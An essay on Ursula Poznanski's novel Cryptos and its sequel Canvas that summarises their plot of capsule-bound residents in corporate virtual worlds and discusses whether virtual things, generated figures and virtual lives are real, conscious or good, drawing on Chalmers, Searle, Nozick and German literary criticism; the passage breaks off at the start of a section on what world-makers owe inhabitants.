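# Ursula Poznanski's Cryptos: virtual worlds, their inhabitants and what is owed to them

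## The novel, its world and its plot

*Cryptos* (2020) is a German-language thriller by the Austrian author Ursula Poznanski for readers aged fourteen and up. It is set in the 22nd century, when most people lie in capsules and live in computer-generated worlds. The heroine, who designs such worlds, finds out that the company running them lets people in the capsules die. Poznanski made her name in 2010 with *Erebos*, which won the German youth literature prize and is about a computer game that sets its players tasks outside the game. Several of her later thrillers also start from a piece of technology, such as *Elanus*, in which a boy spies on people with a drone.

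Loewe published *Cryptos* on 12 August 2020, and the novel won the 2021 SERAPH, a German prize for fantastic literature, for best novel. Christopher Tauber and Timo Grubing have adapted it as a graphic novel, and a sequel, *Canvas*, came out on 13 August 2026.

The people in these virtual worlds are living humans whose bodies lie in capsules on Earth, and the deaths that drive the plot are real. These people are usually called "residents" (*Bewohner* in German). The worlds also contain generated figures, which are animals and monsters that software produces and that don't represent real people.

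### How the capsule system works

In the novel, Earth has ten billion people and little room for them. Desert and floodwater cover large areas, and the floods are spreading. Companies have replaced states: some grow food, some own solar power stations, some build capsules, and Mastermind makes the virtual worlds. Robots do most of the work. A small number of people plant forests, or program and design for Mastermind. Nearly everyone else stays in a capsule, which spares the environment, and lives on a synthetic porridge of turnip purée and chlorinated water. Having a child requires a certificate, because the population has to shrink. This description follows the English synopsis of *Cryptos*, a chapter-by-chapter sales document from Loewe. The synopsis is useful because it includes the ending, but it differs from the printed book in places.

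The best description of the daily routine is in *Canvas* (Poznanski, 2026), where Jana, the heroine of both books, explains it to new readers. A resident puts on an overall full of sensors, which sucks itself onto the skin, then a mask, and slides hands and feet into contact sleeves. The lid closes, and small pictures appear inside the mask, one for each world the resident may enter. The resident picks one aloud.

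Residents need a pass to enter a world. The average resident has passes to about fifteen, out of some 19,000 worlds by the time of the sequel. Points have replaced money. People earn them by playing games, winning challenges or doing tedious jobs in the real world, and swap them for passes. In *Canvas* they can also earn points as "Ambients", who fill dull or unpleasant background roles. Some worlds offer other ways to earn passes. In Kerrybrook, the Irish-looking fishing village where the novel opens, anyone who gathers forty golden mushrooms may choose a pass to one of three other worlds.

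Most worlds are for pleasure, such as a Caribbean beach, a Jane Austen countryside or a reconstruction of sunken Venice. Much of public life has also moved into the capsules. *Natur literarisch programmieren?* (Hollerweger, 2022), a study of nature in the novel, lists a world for the press, one for the courts, a prison desert called Trokar, and "transition worlds" that train people for work on the physical Earth. Jana grew up in a transition world.

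A transfer takes a resident from one virtual world to another in seconds, while an exit returns the resident to their body. Hollerweger explains that ordinary residents exit either by falling asleep or by dying. Those who fall asleep wake up in their capsules for a daily "reality stop" (every 23 hours, according to the synopsis). They shower, exercise, feel their own weight again and mostly hate it. World designers can also leave through exit points that they hide in the scenery.

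Dying in a virtual world hurts, but normally it only wakes the resident. Residents cannot, however, go back to the world where they died, as Kanov (2026) notes in *Zwischen Weltentwurf und Selbstentwurf*, a Vienna master's thesis that follows the printed novel page by page. Designers make use of this rule. When the fantasy world Macandor gets too crowded, Jana releases a horde of fire demons to kill eight per cent of its population. The victims lose their pass and have to go somewhere else.

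Mastermind can use the same mechanism to execute residents. The mask can deliver a lethal electric shock, and the company can secretly mark a resident's personal code for *Tod bei Exit*, death by exit (TBE in the novel, DBE in the synopsis). After that, any exit kills the resident, including falling asleep.

### The deaths in Kerrybrook

On the morning of 15 May, Jana Pasco lets the sun shine in Kerrybrook after three days of drizzle. She is a gifted young designer who looks after three virtual worlds: Kerrybrook, Macandor and the dinosaur world Cretaceous. Then the counter for Kerrybrook shows three dropouts within ten minutes, and soon six. A dropout is a resident who no longer appears anywhere in the system, usually because of serious illness or death. The system reports no trouble at the residential depots, the buildings that house the capsules, and Jana's request for data returns an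 error message. She gets into a capsule to look for herself.

In the village, a fisherman kills himself in front of Jana, and a woman named Zoe Uhland is murdered. Jana goes to her exit point but finds a pigeon with an arrow through it in its place. She transfers to Macandor, where another pigeon falls and an arrow hits Jana in mid-flight. She dies fleeing from a fire demon (a dragon in the synopsis) and wakes up at work.

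Zoe Uhland does not wake up. Jana's boss, Olga Helling, and the head of security, Kurt Lauritz, blame an electric shock from a badly fastened mask. They say nobody has time to investigate because Mastermind is about to open Minus3, a research world where scientists will look for ways to cool the planet by three degrees. They advise Jana to take five days off. Before she goes, she sees that somebody has reshaped the mountains of Macandor so that the peaks spell VERBRENNEN ("burn").

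She pretends to go on holiday. On a virtual beach a dolphin lets her stroke it, and she thinks, "He is not real, I tell myself. But Zoe Uhland was real." So she returns to Macandor to search, spends the night in a hostel, and wakes up there instead of in her capsule. The body of another missing resident, Lennard Menk, lies up in the mountains. None of the exit points she tries lets her out.

In Cretaceous she finds a message from her friend and fellow designer Matisse, warning her that dying is not an illusion. He later meets her in the Austen world and confirms this, telling her that her next exit will kill her. He leads her to an exit point, but it fails too, and she lands in the middle of a battle.

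From here on, Jana is on the run. She asks her brother Monty for help in a London of 1622, leaves word in a message world, and hides in a tree full of books that record her movements. There Matisse tells her that somebody has taken her body from its capsule. With each transfer she has fewer pictures to choose from, and the remaining worlds are more dangerous.

Dead pigeons keep dropping at Jana's feet, now with a letter and a number (R2, S7, C1, P4, T5, O6). An oracle tells her that she needs all seven letters. Each number gives the letter's place in a word. The synopsis never mentions a Y3, but the other six letters are enough to guess the word. Jana works it out in Trokar, the prison world, after attackers have killed her ally Irma and a scorpion has stung Jana. She asks for a transfer to Cryptos, a world that is not among her pictures.

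### The hidden world

Cryptos appears in no catalogue, and only people who know its name can enter. Jana arrives in a white room and meets Tivon, who used to work for Mastermind. She had taken over his design station after he disappeared and never asked where he went. Tivon had used that station to load Cryptos into the system, which is why Mastermind is hunting her. His group sent the pigeons, closed her exits and took her body. Mastermind had meanwhile cut down her transfers and marked her for death by exit, so the closed exits kept her alive.

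The reason for the dropouts is now clear. Storms, floods and fires keep hitting the depots, and Mastermind has stopped warning the people inside. Tivon's group tries to warn them instead, and has been using Kerrybrook as a refuge for residents whose capsules are in danger. It sends its warnings through the daily horoscope that Jana had given the village for fun. The fisherman had received one because his depot was on fire, and a virtual death was a quick way back to his body. Zoe Uhland was also in danger, but Mastermind had marked her, so when a killer forced her out of Kerrybrook, her capsule killed her. Menk turns out to be alive and later helps the group, though the synopsis does not explain how he escaped.

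Jana does not trust any of this at first, and the group does not quite trust her. Kanov notes that they discuss whether to let her body out of its capsule. Then a storm surge threatens a depot on the North Sea. To warn the people asleep in a depot, the group has to find out each person's code, trace them to the world they are visiting, and send a runner. Jana helps, but it takes far too long and they save only a few. Tivon's mother died in a depot that nobody warned. After the flood, Jana visits the news world and finds nothing about it, though there is plenty about newly planted trees.

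Konrad, another member of the group, offers Jana a new identity and a quiet life in the worlds. She asks for a design station. As "Hanna Alt", with a bug in her code that makes her look like a blurred patch, she becomes one of the runners. On one errand, a talkative man delays her in Sokratia, a version of ancient Greece, and she stabs him to get away. The man, Theo Faber, wakes up unharmed in his capsule. He belongs to the family that runs Mastermind.

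The company then marks relatives and friends of the group for death by exit, to force a meeting. The list includes Monty, Tivon's brother Joel, and Irma, whose death in Trokar was only virtual. The group responds with an exit barrier, code that makes a sleeping resident wake up in the virtual world instead of the capsule. Tivon builds a new world, Refugio, to shelter the people under threat. Joel's barrier takes hours to work, and Jana has to keep him awake the whole time. Just before it is ready, masked attackers break in, and the group has to bring everyone into Cryptos.

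### Minus3 and the end

Matisse mentions that the "Alphas", the small elite who can still live well on Earth, will attend the opening of Minus3, and that their bodies will all lie in one luxury depot. Jana bases a plan on this. Her colleague Rick gets her a service pass, but only in her real name, so Mastermind can find her as soon as she uses it. She cycles to a capsule well away from the group's headquarters and goes in on the evening of 23 May.

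At the opening, Gregor Faber, the head of Mastermind, explains that he wants the project to cool the planet, but mainly to get rid of three billion people so that the other seven billion can live decently. Hollerweger points out that the "3" in the project's name stands for both aims.

Jana walks up to the lectern and announces that nobody can leave. Rick has given Minus3 the settings of a prison world, without exits or transfers, and her friends have taken Lauritz, Gregor Faber and Theo Faber out of their capsules in the luxury depot. If anything happens to her, those three will die. Lauritz has her led away despite Theo's protests, then tortures her and shoots her in the leg and shoulder to learn where Cryptos is. Tivon gets her out of her capsule at the last moment.

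The group wakes Theo and asks him to work with them. They also go to fetch Irma from what they believe is her capsule, but find a stranger in it, Babette, whom Jana recognises as Zoe Uhland's killer. The synopsis does not make clear what became of Irma.

Jana then builds one more world, an island she names MinusZero (*MinusNull* in German), and offers a deal. Everyone stuck in Minus3 may go free except Faber, Lauritz and a group of scientists, who must move to the island. She and Tivon persuade Theo and Babette to go too. Theo cannot stand it there, and after some days he agrees to take over Mastermind, with Konrad and a few others to advise him. Real work on repairing the planet begins, but it will take a long time, and until then people will go on living in their capsules.

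The last chapter opens with the same sentence as the first, in which Jana lets the sun shine in Kerrybrook. She and Tivon have moved into a depot together, and the friends meet in the village. The synopsis ends with the wistful question of whether the other has ever seen the ocean. In the passage Hollerweger quotes from the final scene, a breeze carries up the smell of salt and seaweed, and Jana thinks, "Perfect. But not real."

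*Canvas* begins about a year later, and its recap differs slightly from the synopsis. Gregor Faber, who is on the island according to the synopsis, has retired to his estate. It is Lauritz who has been in MinusZero, in a villa with a pool, because Theo thought an Alpha would not cope in Trokar. The depots have a working warning system again. Theo rarely comes to work, so Olga and Konrad run the company. The new plot begins with residents vanishing from the system and Lauritz missing from his capsule.

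## Who or what lives in the virtual worlds

A visitor to Macandor, Jana's fantasy world, meets elves, dwarves, demons and birds, and the same system draws all of them. Some have a person behind them and others are only software. Visitors can't tell them apart by looks, and the plot depends on this more than once.

### Elves, demons and a talking book

The elves are people, and as far as the text shows, so are Macandor's gnomes, dwarves, sylphs (spirits of the air) and Gornaks. A Gornak is a huge, gnarled creature with a crest of spines on its back, and Jana says in *Canvas* that nobody would suspect her inside one. In worlds with a human population, by contrast, residents usually keep their own faces and must pay points for a different one unless they have a designer's rights.

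The clearest sign that the elves are people is a statistic in the first pages of *Cryptos*. Jana watches a counter that gives the share of residents present in each world. When some of her fire demons set out for Zaina, a new city of elves with weak walls, she hopes that the elves they burn there will bring her up to her target of eight per cent. The demons aren't counted because they are not residents. She keeps winged ones in stock for elves who try to fly away, and before her pretended holiday she removes the whole horde, which she treats as housekeeping. But when a resident drops out of the system, she has to look up the personal code and report it so that somebody goes to the depot and checks.

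The dinosaurs of Cretaceous and the dolphin on the holiday beach are generated figures too. Other software has only a voice. Jana's info assistant greets her by name, and when she asks what error has occurred, it cheerfully replies that it has no information. The horoscope in Kerrybrook is also friendly, until it tells Jana in *Canvas* to keep out of things that don't concern her. When she asks what that is supposed to mean, it replies that it means exactly what it said. Jana concludes that somebody with design rights has tampered with the horoscope, not that it has turned against her.

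In the synopsis of Poznanski's novel, Jana is in Aimera, the world with the tree full of books. She talks to one of the books because she knows that somebody is watching her and altering the scenery from a design station. After she has slept, the book warns her to run, and a giant comes after her. A person is communicating with her through the book.

One creature in *Canvas* is harder to classify. In Paranormal, a haunted city, a grey figure with lidless white eyes throws Jana to the ground and gurgles something that could, with a lot of imagination, be her name. She thinks of it as a ghoul and leaves. It might be a generated monster, a resident having fun, or someone the world's designer hired to frighten visitors. Even if it did say her name, that wouldn't show which it is, because the info assistant and the horoscope have her name too.

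Jana's word for the difference is *echt*, meaning real. The dolphin is *nicht echt*, and the murdered Zoe Uhland was *echt*. Kanov treats this comparison as the point where Jana stops reacting to trouble and begins to act, because Zoe's death marks a limit that nobody can simulate. The body that Jana found dying in Kerrybrook was as computer-generated as the dolphin, but Zoe was *echt* because she was also a woman in a capsule somewhere else, who could feel the wound and is now dead. Jana is asking whether anybody is there, which is a separate question from whether a virtual dolphin might still be a real object of some sort.

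### Connected from outside

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes "biosims" from "pure sims" in *Reality+* (2022), a book about virtual worlds and the possibility that we already live in one. A biosim, like Neo in *The Matrix*, is connected to the simulation but has a biological brain outside it. A pure sim exists wholly inside the simulation, and the computer simulates its mind along with everything around it. One simulation can contain both.

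The residents in *Cryptos* are biosims, which means they have bodies outside the virtual worlds. Those bodies eat, wake up and drown when a depot floods. A pure sim would have no body to wake up in, so it could not die by exiting.

*Canvas* adds the example of Henry Straka, a climate historian who jumps off a cliff in the research world MinusZero. For a resident, such a death is just a quick way to leave the world. The next day, workers find him dead behind a compressor in the basement of another depot, probably with a broken neck.

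Jana's own body also goes missing from its capsule for a while. Kanov notes that after Jana learns this, she can still feel touch but feels as if she had lost the connection to herself. Her experiences still depend on a living brain, though she doesn't know where it is.

The missing residents of *Canvas*, whom Jana and her colleagues have been puzzling over for two weeks, are people of the same kind. They don't seem to have died, and most of them come from depots around the *Westgürtel*, a zone near one of the big planting projects. Elvina, a friend from the Cryptos group, has set off in a solar vehicle to see for herself, and nobody has heard from her for two weeks either. Somebody on a message board is looking for a brother who should have come back to the world Goldrush a week ago.

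In the first seven chapters, nobody finds out where these people went. No character raises the idea that they have moved into the computer for good, though a reader of science fiction may suspect it. Elvina's trip suggests that she expects to find the answer in the physical world. The ghoul, whose nature is left unresolved, is the only character in those chapters who might be a simulated person.

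### People hired as scenery

In most video games, software controls the background characters, called non-player characters (NPCs). Kanov discusses them in connection with *Full Dive*, Nina Scheweling's novel about young people who test a fantasy game. The hero is polite to the game's NPCs even though they can hold only limited conversations and have no life beyond their function in the story.

Mastermind's worlds reverse this arrangement. Ambients are living people who take jobs as NPCs. Jana gives the example of Fraternité, a world about the French Revolution, which has plenty of citizens and revolutionaries but regularly needs nobles who are willing to be beheaded. The beheading hurts, though nobody really dies of it. Jana has recently advertised for three pirates to be hanged in public in JollyRoger, her pirate world, so that the other pirates can see what they are risking. Beggars are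 in particular demand, as are guards who stand next to a gate all day.

She built the world Canvas because adverts like these were scattered all over the system. Every resident can enter it without earning a pass. Visitors arrive on a round plaza with paths leading out in a star shape. Transparent figures stand motionless along the paths, each showing the body that goes with a job, and a control panel sorts them by world, role or pay. Anyone who accepts a job gets a temporary pass to that job's world and then up to fifty points. Jobs likely to be especially unpleasant or boring earn the most.

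The applicant's own body doesn't matter. If Jana signed on as a castle guard, she would be 1.90 metres tall and as broad as a wardrobe. The world's name refers to this, since anyone can become anything there, just as a painter can put anything on an empty canvas.

Elsie, who has just finished a Roman world called Imperium, will probably be the biggest customer. Matisse guesses that its Colosseum holds 50,000 spectators. Elsie proudly reports 3,000 applications for passes, and Tivon mutters that she is only 47,000 short. Jana expects her to need a vast number of Ambients, who would earn hardly more than one point each because sitting in a toga and cheering is easy work. Canvas currently lists nearly 3,000 jobs across the whole system, and Elsie would have to advertise almost sixteen times as many to fill the empty seats.

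The designers can produce creatures that move and react, and football video games have had software crowds for decades, so it is unclear why Jana doesn't just generate 47,000 Romans. She explains only that Ambients make the experience perfect for everyone else. Loewe Verlag's page for the sequel, *Canvas (Cryptos, Band 2)*, gives much the same reason, that the jobs make everything seem as real as possible. Neither explains why a generated Roman would seem less real, so any further answer is inference.

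People may be employed as beggars and guards because residents care who is watching them. A gladiator may get more out of his victory if he knows that the crowd is made of people than if he suspects that it is simulated. This seems likelier than the explanation that Mastermind's software is good at animals and monsters but bad at people. That might explain the demand for beggars, who have to deal with passers-by, but not for guards, who have almost nothing to do. The jobs also give workers a glimpse of worlds whose passes most people can't afford. When Jana looks for a waiter's job on the luxury liner in Cruise, somebody has already taken it. There is also a reason from outside the story: the plot needs Jana in disguise.

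She finds one in 1412, a medieval town that needs someone to play an old beggar woman. The beggar has no teeth, hardly any hair and a lump on her forehead. She has to hobble through the streets begging and put up with blows and kicks, though she may curse her attackers and spit after them. Jana will be the one kicked, even by people who take the beggar for part of the scenery.

### Could a fire demon be conscious?

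A being is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. The resident inside a burning elf is conscious and in pain. Whether the demon feels anything is a question that Jana never asks, and the story doesn't answer it. The best-known argument that a generated figure could be conscious comes from functionalism, the view that minds depend on what a system does and how it is organised. It has three premises:

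1. What makes a brain conscious is its functional organisation, meaning the way its parts take in signals, affect one another and produce behaviour. Anything with the same organisation would be conscious too, whatever its material.
2. A computer could have that organisation, for instance by simulating a human brain cell by cell.
3. A program of this sort could control a figure in a virtual world.

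It follows that a generated figure could be conscious. The second and third premises are largely about what engineers could build in principle, and most of the dispute is about the first.

The biological objection is that a simulation usually lacks the powers of what it simulates. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Similarly, the fire of Jana's demons can kill an elf inside the simulation, but it has never burned a capsule. Searle thought that consciousness needs the causal powers of a brain, and that running the right program doesn't supply them.

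The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a newer version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Software can move from one computer to another, but what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of. Its cells have to keep themselves alive, and much of the brain's work is keeping the body alive. If consciousness arises from this, a program that copies only the pattern of signals leaves out what produces it. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but does not claim to have ruled it out.

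Functionalists reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds, even though simulated rain isn't wet. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like addition or more like rain, so the rainstorm example doesn't settle whether simulated pain is real.

Chalmers also has a positive argument that chips can support consciousness. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If chips can't support consciousness, the person's experience must disappear, either all at once, when a single chip is installed, or slowly, while the person behaves as before and keeps insisting that colours look as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the experience would stay. A defender of the biological view can answer that if staying alive is part of a neuron's job, no ordinary chip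 does the same job. The replacement argument is a good reason to take the first premise seriously, but it won't persuade somebody who denies from the start that a chip could do a neuron's job.

Some researchers try to make progress without settling this. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025) start from scientific theories of consciousness and work out what we should expect to find inside a conscious machine if each were true. On one such theory, information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available to many processes at once. An AI system with that kind of architecture would be a somewhat better candidate for consciousness than one without it, though not a certain one. Behaviour is a poor guide by comparison, because a system can imitate the way conscious people talk.

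By this standard, Jana is better placed at her design station to judge whether a demon feels anything than any resident is in Macandor. The demon's attack isn't evidence of an inner life, and neither is the assistant's cheerfulness, which a programmer may have chosen. She would have to look at how the programs work. Poznanski doesn't describe them, but flying, finding an elf and breathing fire don't require anything like a simulated human brain. Even a reader who accepts all three premises has no particular reason to think that these demons feel anything.

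Jana's practical problem is knowing who is behind a face. In Macandor she becomes suspicious of a sylph because she can't see his personal details, and behind the sylph is Babette, a real killer. Later somebody poses as Tivon's brother Joel, and Jana notices only at the last minute. In the world StayInTouch, people must give a name and personal code to post on the message boards. Mastermind introduced this rule after people had covered the boards with insults.

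Checks like these lead back to a registered human being. They can fail, as the sylph shows, and even when they work, they can't detect experience in software. Jana's counter would show the same percentages if every demon in Macandor were conscious.

### The boy in the white room

Karl Olsberg's *Boy in a White Room*, another of the novels in Kanov's thesis, has the kind of hero that *Cryptos* lacks. Manuel wakes up in a white cube with no memories. A man who says he is his father tells him that he is in hospital, badly injured, and that electrodes in his brain connect him to a virtual world. In Chalmers's terms, Manuel has every reason to think he is a biosim.

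Manuel's father has a Middle-earth built for him, where Manuel meets Alandil. He assumes Alandil is the work of an AI, then discovers that a woman has been playing the part on his father's instructions. A visitor to 1412 might make the same mistake about the beggar. Manuel loses faith in the whole arrangement. Two people who say they are on his side help him escape into what he believes is his own body, where the light and pain are almost unbearable.

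That world is a simulation as well. At the end a psychologist, Eva Hausmann, tells him that it is 2057 and that researchers once scanned a boy's brain and built a simulation from it. She describes this as the moment when they killed him. The worlds he has passed through were tests, and the experimenters switched off earlier versions of him that failed. Manuel has been a pure sim who took himself for a biosim. He also closely resembles the case in the functionalist's second premise, a human brain rebuilt as a program. Olsberg has him narrate the story, including his fear and anger, so a reader takes his consciousness for granted from the first page.

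Waking up in a heavy, aching body convinces Jana's residents that they are back in the real world. It also convinced Manuel, whose escape turned out to be false, so in principle somebody could fake the daily reality stop in *Cryptos* too. Poznanski gives no hint of this, and the floods and fires that destroy the depots matter in her story because they are real.

Manuel falls back on Descartes for certainty. Even if all his senses deceive him, he is thinking, and so he must exist. But this proves his existence only to himself, because no one else has access to his thoughts. When Eva finally asks whether he is human, he says yes, but she can't check his answer, and a program that felt nothing could have given the same one.

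## Whether a virtual life is real and good

Manuel cannot find out which world he is in, but Jana's residents know where they are, because they get into the capsules themselves and choose where to go. So they have little reason to ask whether they might be living in a virtual world without realising it. They do have reason to ask whether the things they meet there are real, and whether a life spent among those things is a good one. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a real life may be miserable, and somebody who thinks a virtual beach is unreal may still think an afternoon on it worthwhile.

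In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that either almost every civilisation dies out before it can simulate conscious minds in large numbers, or almost none of those that could do so simulates people like its own ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation ourselves. If many of these simulations existed, simulated people would vastly outnumber everyone else, and nothing in our experience would tell us which group we belonged to. The argument depends on simulations that create additional minds, but Mastermind creates none. Each resident has one brain in one capsule, so residents can never outnumber bodies.

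### The dolphin and the horoscope

Chalmers argues in *Reality+* that virtual things are real. On his account, the dolphin that Jana strokes on her pretended holiday is a digital object, a structure of data in a computer. It exists, and it has effects, such as making her feel smooth skin and prompting the thought that sends her back to Macandor. It would still exist if she stopped believing in it. It needn't be an illusion either, since a resident who takes it for a virtual dolphin isn't mistaken. Chalmers accepts that it isn't a genuine dolphin, but he thinks the virtual versions of some other things are genuine, such as a conversation in a virtual world.

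A virtual world can contain a real warning, because a warning needs a sender, a reader and a true message, and all of these can exist there. In Kerrybrook, for example, a fisherman read a warning in his horoscope while a real fire burned around his capsule. The warning was true, even though the horoscope is only a program in a virtual village and, as Kanov notes, one member of Tivon's group calls it silly.

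Violence is a harder case. Many residents take killing lightly because the dead usually wake up, but Jana does not. According to Kanov, she insists that carrying out an act is different from imagining it and has moral consequences. When she stabs Theo Faber in Sokratia, he survives, so she hasn't murdered him. But she has really hurt a living man and thrown him out of a world he was enjoying.

Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argue against Chalmers in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019) that virtual objects are fictional, like the objects in a game of make-believe. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears use the stumps as props, but there are no bears in the wood. Similarly, Mastermind's computers contain data that help a resident imagine a dolphin, but data don't have smooth skin. Chalmers can reply that being smooth means something different for a virtual thing. Still,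 the objection seems right about the dolphin. It is much weaker for the horoscope or the stabbing, where nobody has to pretend anything. The worlds of *Cryptos* probably combine make-believe scenery with things people really do to one another.

### Nozick's machine and the capsules

The standard thought experiment about whether such a life could be good comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Imagine a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose your experiences in advance, for two years at a time. Once inside, you don't know that you are in the tank and think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and his argument runs roughly like this:

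1. If only the way life feels from the inside mattered, nobody would have a good reason to refuse, because the machine can supply better experiences than ordinary life.
2. We do have good reasons to refuse.
3. So something matters besides the way life feels.

One reason Nozick gives for step 2 is that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Someone in the tank only feels as if they are writing a novel. Jana's residents can't really sail a pirate ship or meet a dinosaur, but they can make friends, because the friends are there too, in other capsules. Nobody has fixed in advance how their day will go, so they can also fail, or suffer harm they didn't choose, as the elves of Zaina did when they burned.

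We also want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick thinks nobody can say whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. We can say what Jana is like, because she keeps Joel awake for hours and holds out under torture in Minus3. Her courage is her own, even though the system flatters her in other ways. In a passage that Hollerweger quotes from early in the novel, Jana says that in the virtual worlds it is as if reality had been given an "Upgrade". She moves more smoothly, Mastermind has made her voice fuller, and a mirror would show her the best possible version of herself.

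Nozick's remaining complaint fits the capsules better. The machine confines people to a reality made by other people, and it can be only as deep as they managed to make it. The sun shines in Kerrybrook because Jana thinks three days of drizzle are enough. Hollerweger points out that animals appear just in time to complete a scene, such as the dolphin off the beach or a lizard on a stone in Sokratia. Mastermind has rebuilt the Great Barrier Reef, which climate change has destroyed. A marine biologist diving there might learn what the designer had found in old documentaries, but she couldn't discover anything new about coral.

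The other residents are the exception, because no designer makes them. Kanov says that imagination produces no real surprises and that Jana has to learn from her worlds only when someone interferes with them.

Residents of the virtual worlds in *Cryptos* also give up less than most of Nozick's readers would. Those readers would be leaving a tolerable life, and the machine would let them out only briefly every two years. Residents return to their bodies every day, but have very little to return to. Stetter (2023), in *Nachhaltigkeit in der Literaturdidaktik*, a set of slides on teaching literature and sustainability, quotes the scene in which Jana leaves for her holiday, going from unit 209, on the second basement level of a converted underground car park, to warm sand under the first stars. The unit has concrete walls, a washbasin and an open capsule. It also has a toilet, but most people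 avoid it because the overall they wear deals with waste while they are away. Getting used to toilets again was one of the hardest parts of Jana's own return to the real world.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that a machine had simulated their lives so far and that they could now leave it. A large majority preferred to stay when told they would wake up as prisoners in a maximum-security jail. When told only that their real life was different, they split roughly evenly. So part of our reluctance to enter Nozick's tank is probably attachment to the life we already have. The residents in *Cryptos* are attached to their life in the capsules, and their Earth is more like the jail. Their staying therefore doesn't show that they care only about pleasant experiences. They may care a good deal about reality but find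 little in it worth having.

MinusZero, the island where Jana puts her enemies, comes closer to a fair test. She is tempted to make it bare and ugly, but according to Hollerweger she gives it a gentle coastline, purple-flowering heath, a shoal of silvery fish, three cormorants and a pair of sea eagles. Theo can't stand it for more than a few days. Nozick could cite him as someone with beautiful surroundings and a bad life. But Theo is also unhappy there, so someone who thinks only experience counts can explain the case just as well.

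### Perfect and real

Jana never works out a theory of this, but she keeps passing judgement on it. In the beach scene that Stetter quotes, she thinks that the real world is of course the only place where one can really change and improve things, and that she finds this completely meaningless at that moment. She has the first half of that thought within the first seventy pages and shrugs it off, although Kanov presents it as an insight she reaches in the course of the story. She cares more about it after she sees what happens in the depots.

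Jana's reaction when her body disappears is more ambiguous. Kanov concludes from her feeling of disconnection that a stable sense of self needs a physical anchor, not just perception. The scene may not support that much, because Jana's senses work as before and she feels cut off after Matisse has told her that her body is gone. It does show that she cares where her body is even when this makes no difference to what she sees and touches, which is close to Nozick's point.

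Near the end, Jana kisses Tivon on Earth. She thinks that the kiss is not perfect but is *echt* (real), and that it is her first in the real world, which suggests that she would count a virtual kiss as a kiss. She believes she recognises "real life" in its imperfection. On the last page, back in Kerrybrook, she reverses the words: "Perfekt. Aber nicht echt." Hollerweger reads *echt* and *perfekt* as opposites that the novel uses to sort experiences, including those of nature and of other people.

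But neither word means "good". Jana clearly values the kiss, although it isn't perfect. In the last scene, *nicht echt* presumably describes the sea breeze. It can't describe the friends who have come to the village, because by the standard that Jana applied to Zoe Uhland they are as *echt* as she is. So the last line is a judgement on the scenery. It expresses some regret, since a real coast like this one is hard to find by then, but it doesn't imply that Jana is wasting her evening.

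### A refuge or a place to grow up

Critics disagree about what the virtual worlds do for the people in them. In the first pages Jana says she would love to live in Kerrybrook herself. Grimm and Lehnert (2024), in *Idyllen und Sehnsuchtsorte in Literatur und Medien für Kinder und Jugendliche*, compare her with a girl in Astrid Lindgren's Bullerby stories who pities everyone who lives anywhere else. Both places are idylls in that they are small, harmonious and free from want. Writers produce an idyll partly by leaving things out, and Jana has left the depot out of Kerrybrook. In the same volume, Johannes Krause takes her wish as the title of an essay on the purpose of the virtual idyll in *Cryptos* and the video game *The Talos Principle*.

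Hollerweger is more critical of the idyll. She borrows Michel Foucault's distinction between a society's normal spaces, its utopias (perfected places that don't really exist) and its heterotopias (counter-places with restricted entry). She treats the ordinary virtual worlds as the utopia. They give residents an easier and more varied life that does less harm to the climate, but also make residents blind to the Earth and dependent on the system for survival. Cryptos and Minus3 are both heterotopias whose founders want to clean up the real world, though only Gregor Faber wants to do it by getting rid of people. In her view, the story gradually discredits the idea that virtual nature could solve real problems, even though the virtual worlds are still running at the end.

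Hollerweger returned to the subject with Anna Stemmann in *Digitale Räume als Realitätsupgrade* (2023), an article on what the real and virtual spaces in the novel mean. Kanov draws on it to claim that the narrative constructs the opposition between *echt* and virtual through the characters' statements, the plot and Poznanski's choice of words, and that the opposition is not a fact about the worlds. This is a convincing account of the values attached to each side, since "Upgrade" is Jana's word and she is hardly neutral. But it would go too far if applied to the difference itself, because a flooded depot kills the people in it whatever anyone calls it.

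Kanov counts both that article and Krause's essay among studies that treat virtual worlds as places of retreat or refuge, and she wants to show that young characters can also grow up in them. She avoids the term "real world" and speaks of a primary and a secondary reality, without ranking them. She argues that Jana's decisive step is from the official worlds into Cryptos, not from Earth into a virtual world. In Cryptos, Jana stops defining herself by her success at Mastermind and begins to take responsibility for other people. Kanov adds the condition that a character must be able to tell the realities apart. Manuel can't, and he becomes disoriented.

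Hollerweger and Kanov are to some extent describing different people. Jana has a job on Earth, a designer's rights and the skill to build a world when she needs one, so virtual worlds plausibly help her find out who she is. Kanov herself says that access to such spaces depends on privilege. A resident with fifteen passes has fewer of these chances, and Hollerweger's worry about blindness fits that resident better. Kanov's refusal to rank the two realities is also hard to reconcile with her own remark that lasting improvement is possible only in the primary one.

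The same contrast appears in teaching materials. The university students whose ideas Stetter collected in 2023 suggested a debate on the motion that life should move into virtual worlds, and a two-column table contrasting the real and virtual worlds. The debate looks more promising, because the table would put Jana's friends in the same column as the dolphin.

In *Roman als Comicsequenz darstellen*, a worksheet from the Austrian textbook publisher Österreichischer Bundesverlag, pupils work in groups of three to turn an extract from the novel into a six-picture comic. They then write 250 to 300 words as a world designer like Jana. They name their world and describe its temperature, its inhabitants, their customs and an ordinary day there, but they aren't required to explain how anyone gets out.

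## What the makers of a world owe its inhabitants

When *Cryptos* opens, Jana's fire demons have burned seven per cent of Macandor's residents in three days, just short of her target of eight. She admits that this wasn't nice of her, but she is in good spirits. When Matisse tells her with a grin that she is pretty merciless ("gnadenlos") to her people, she replies that things have to stay interesting.

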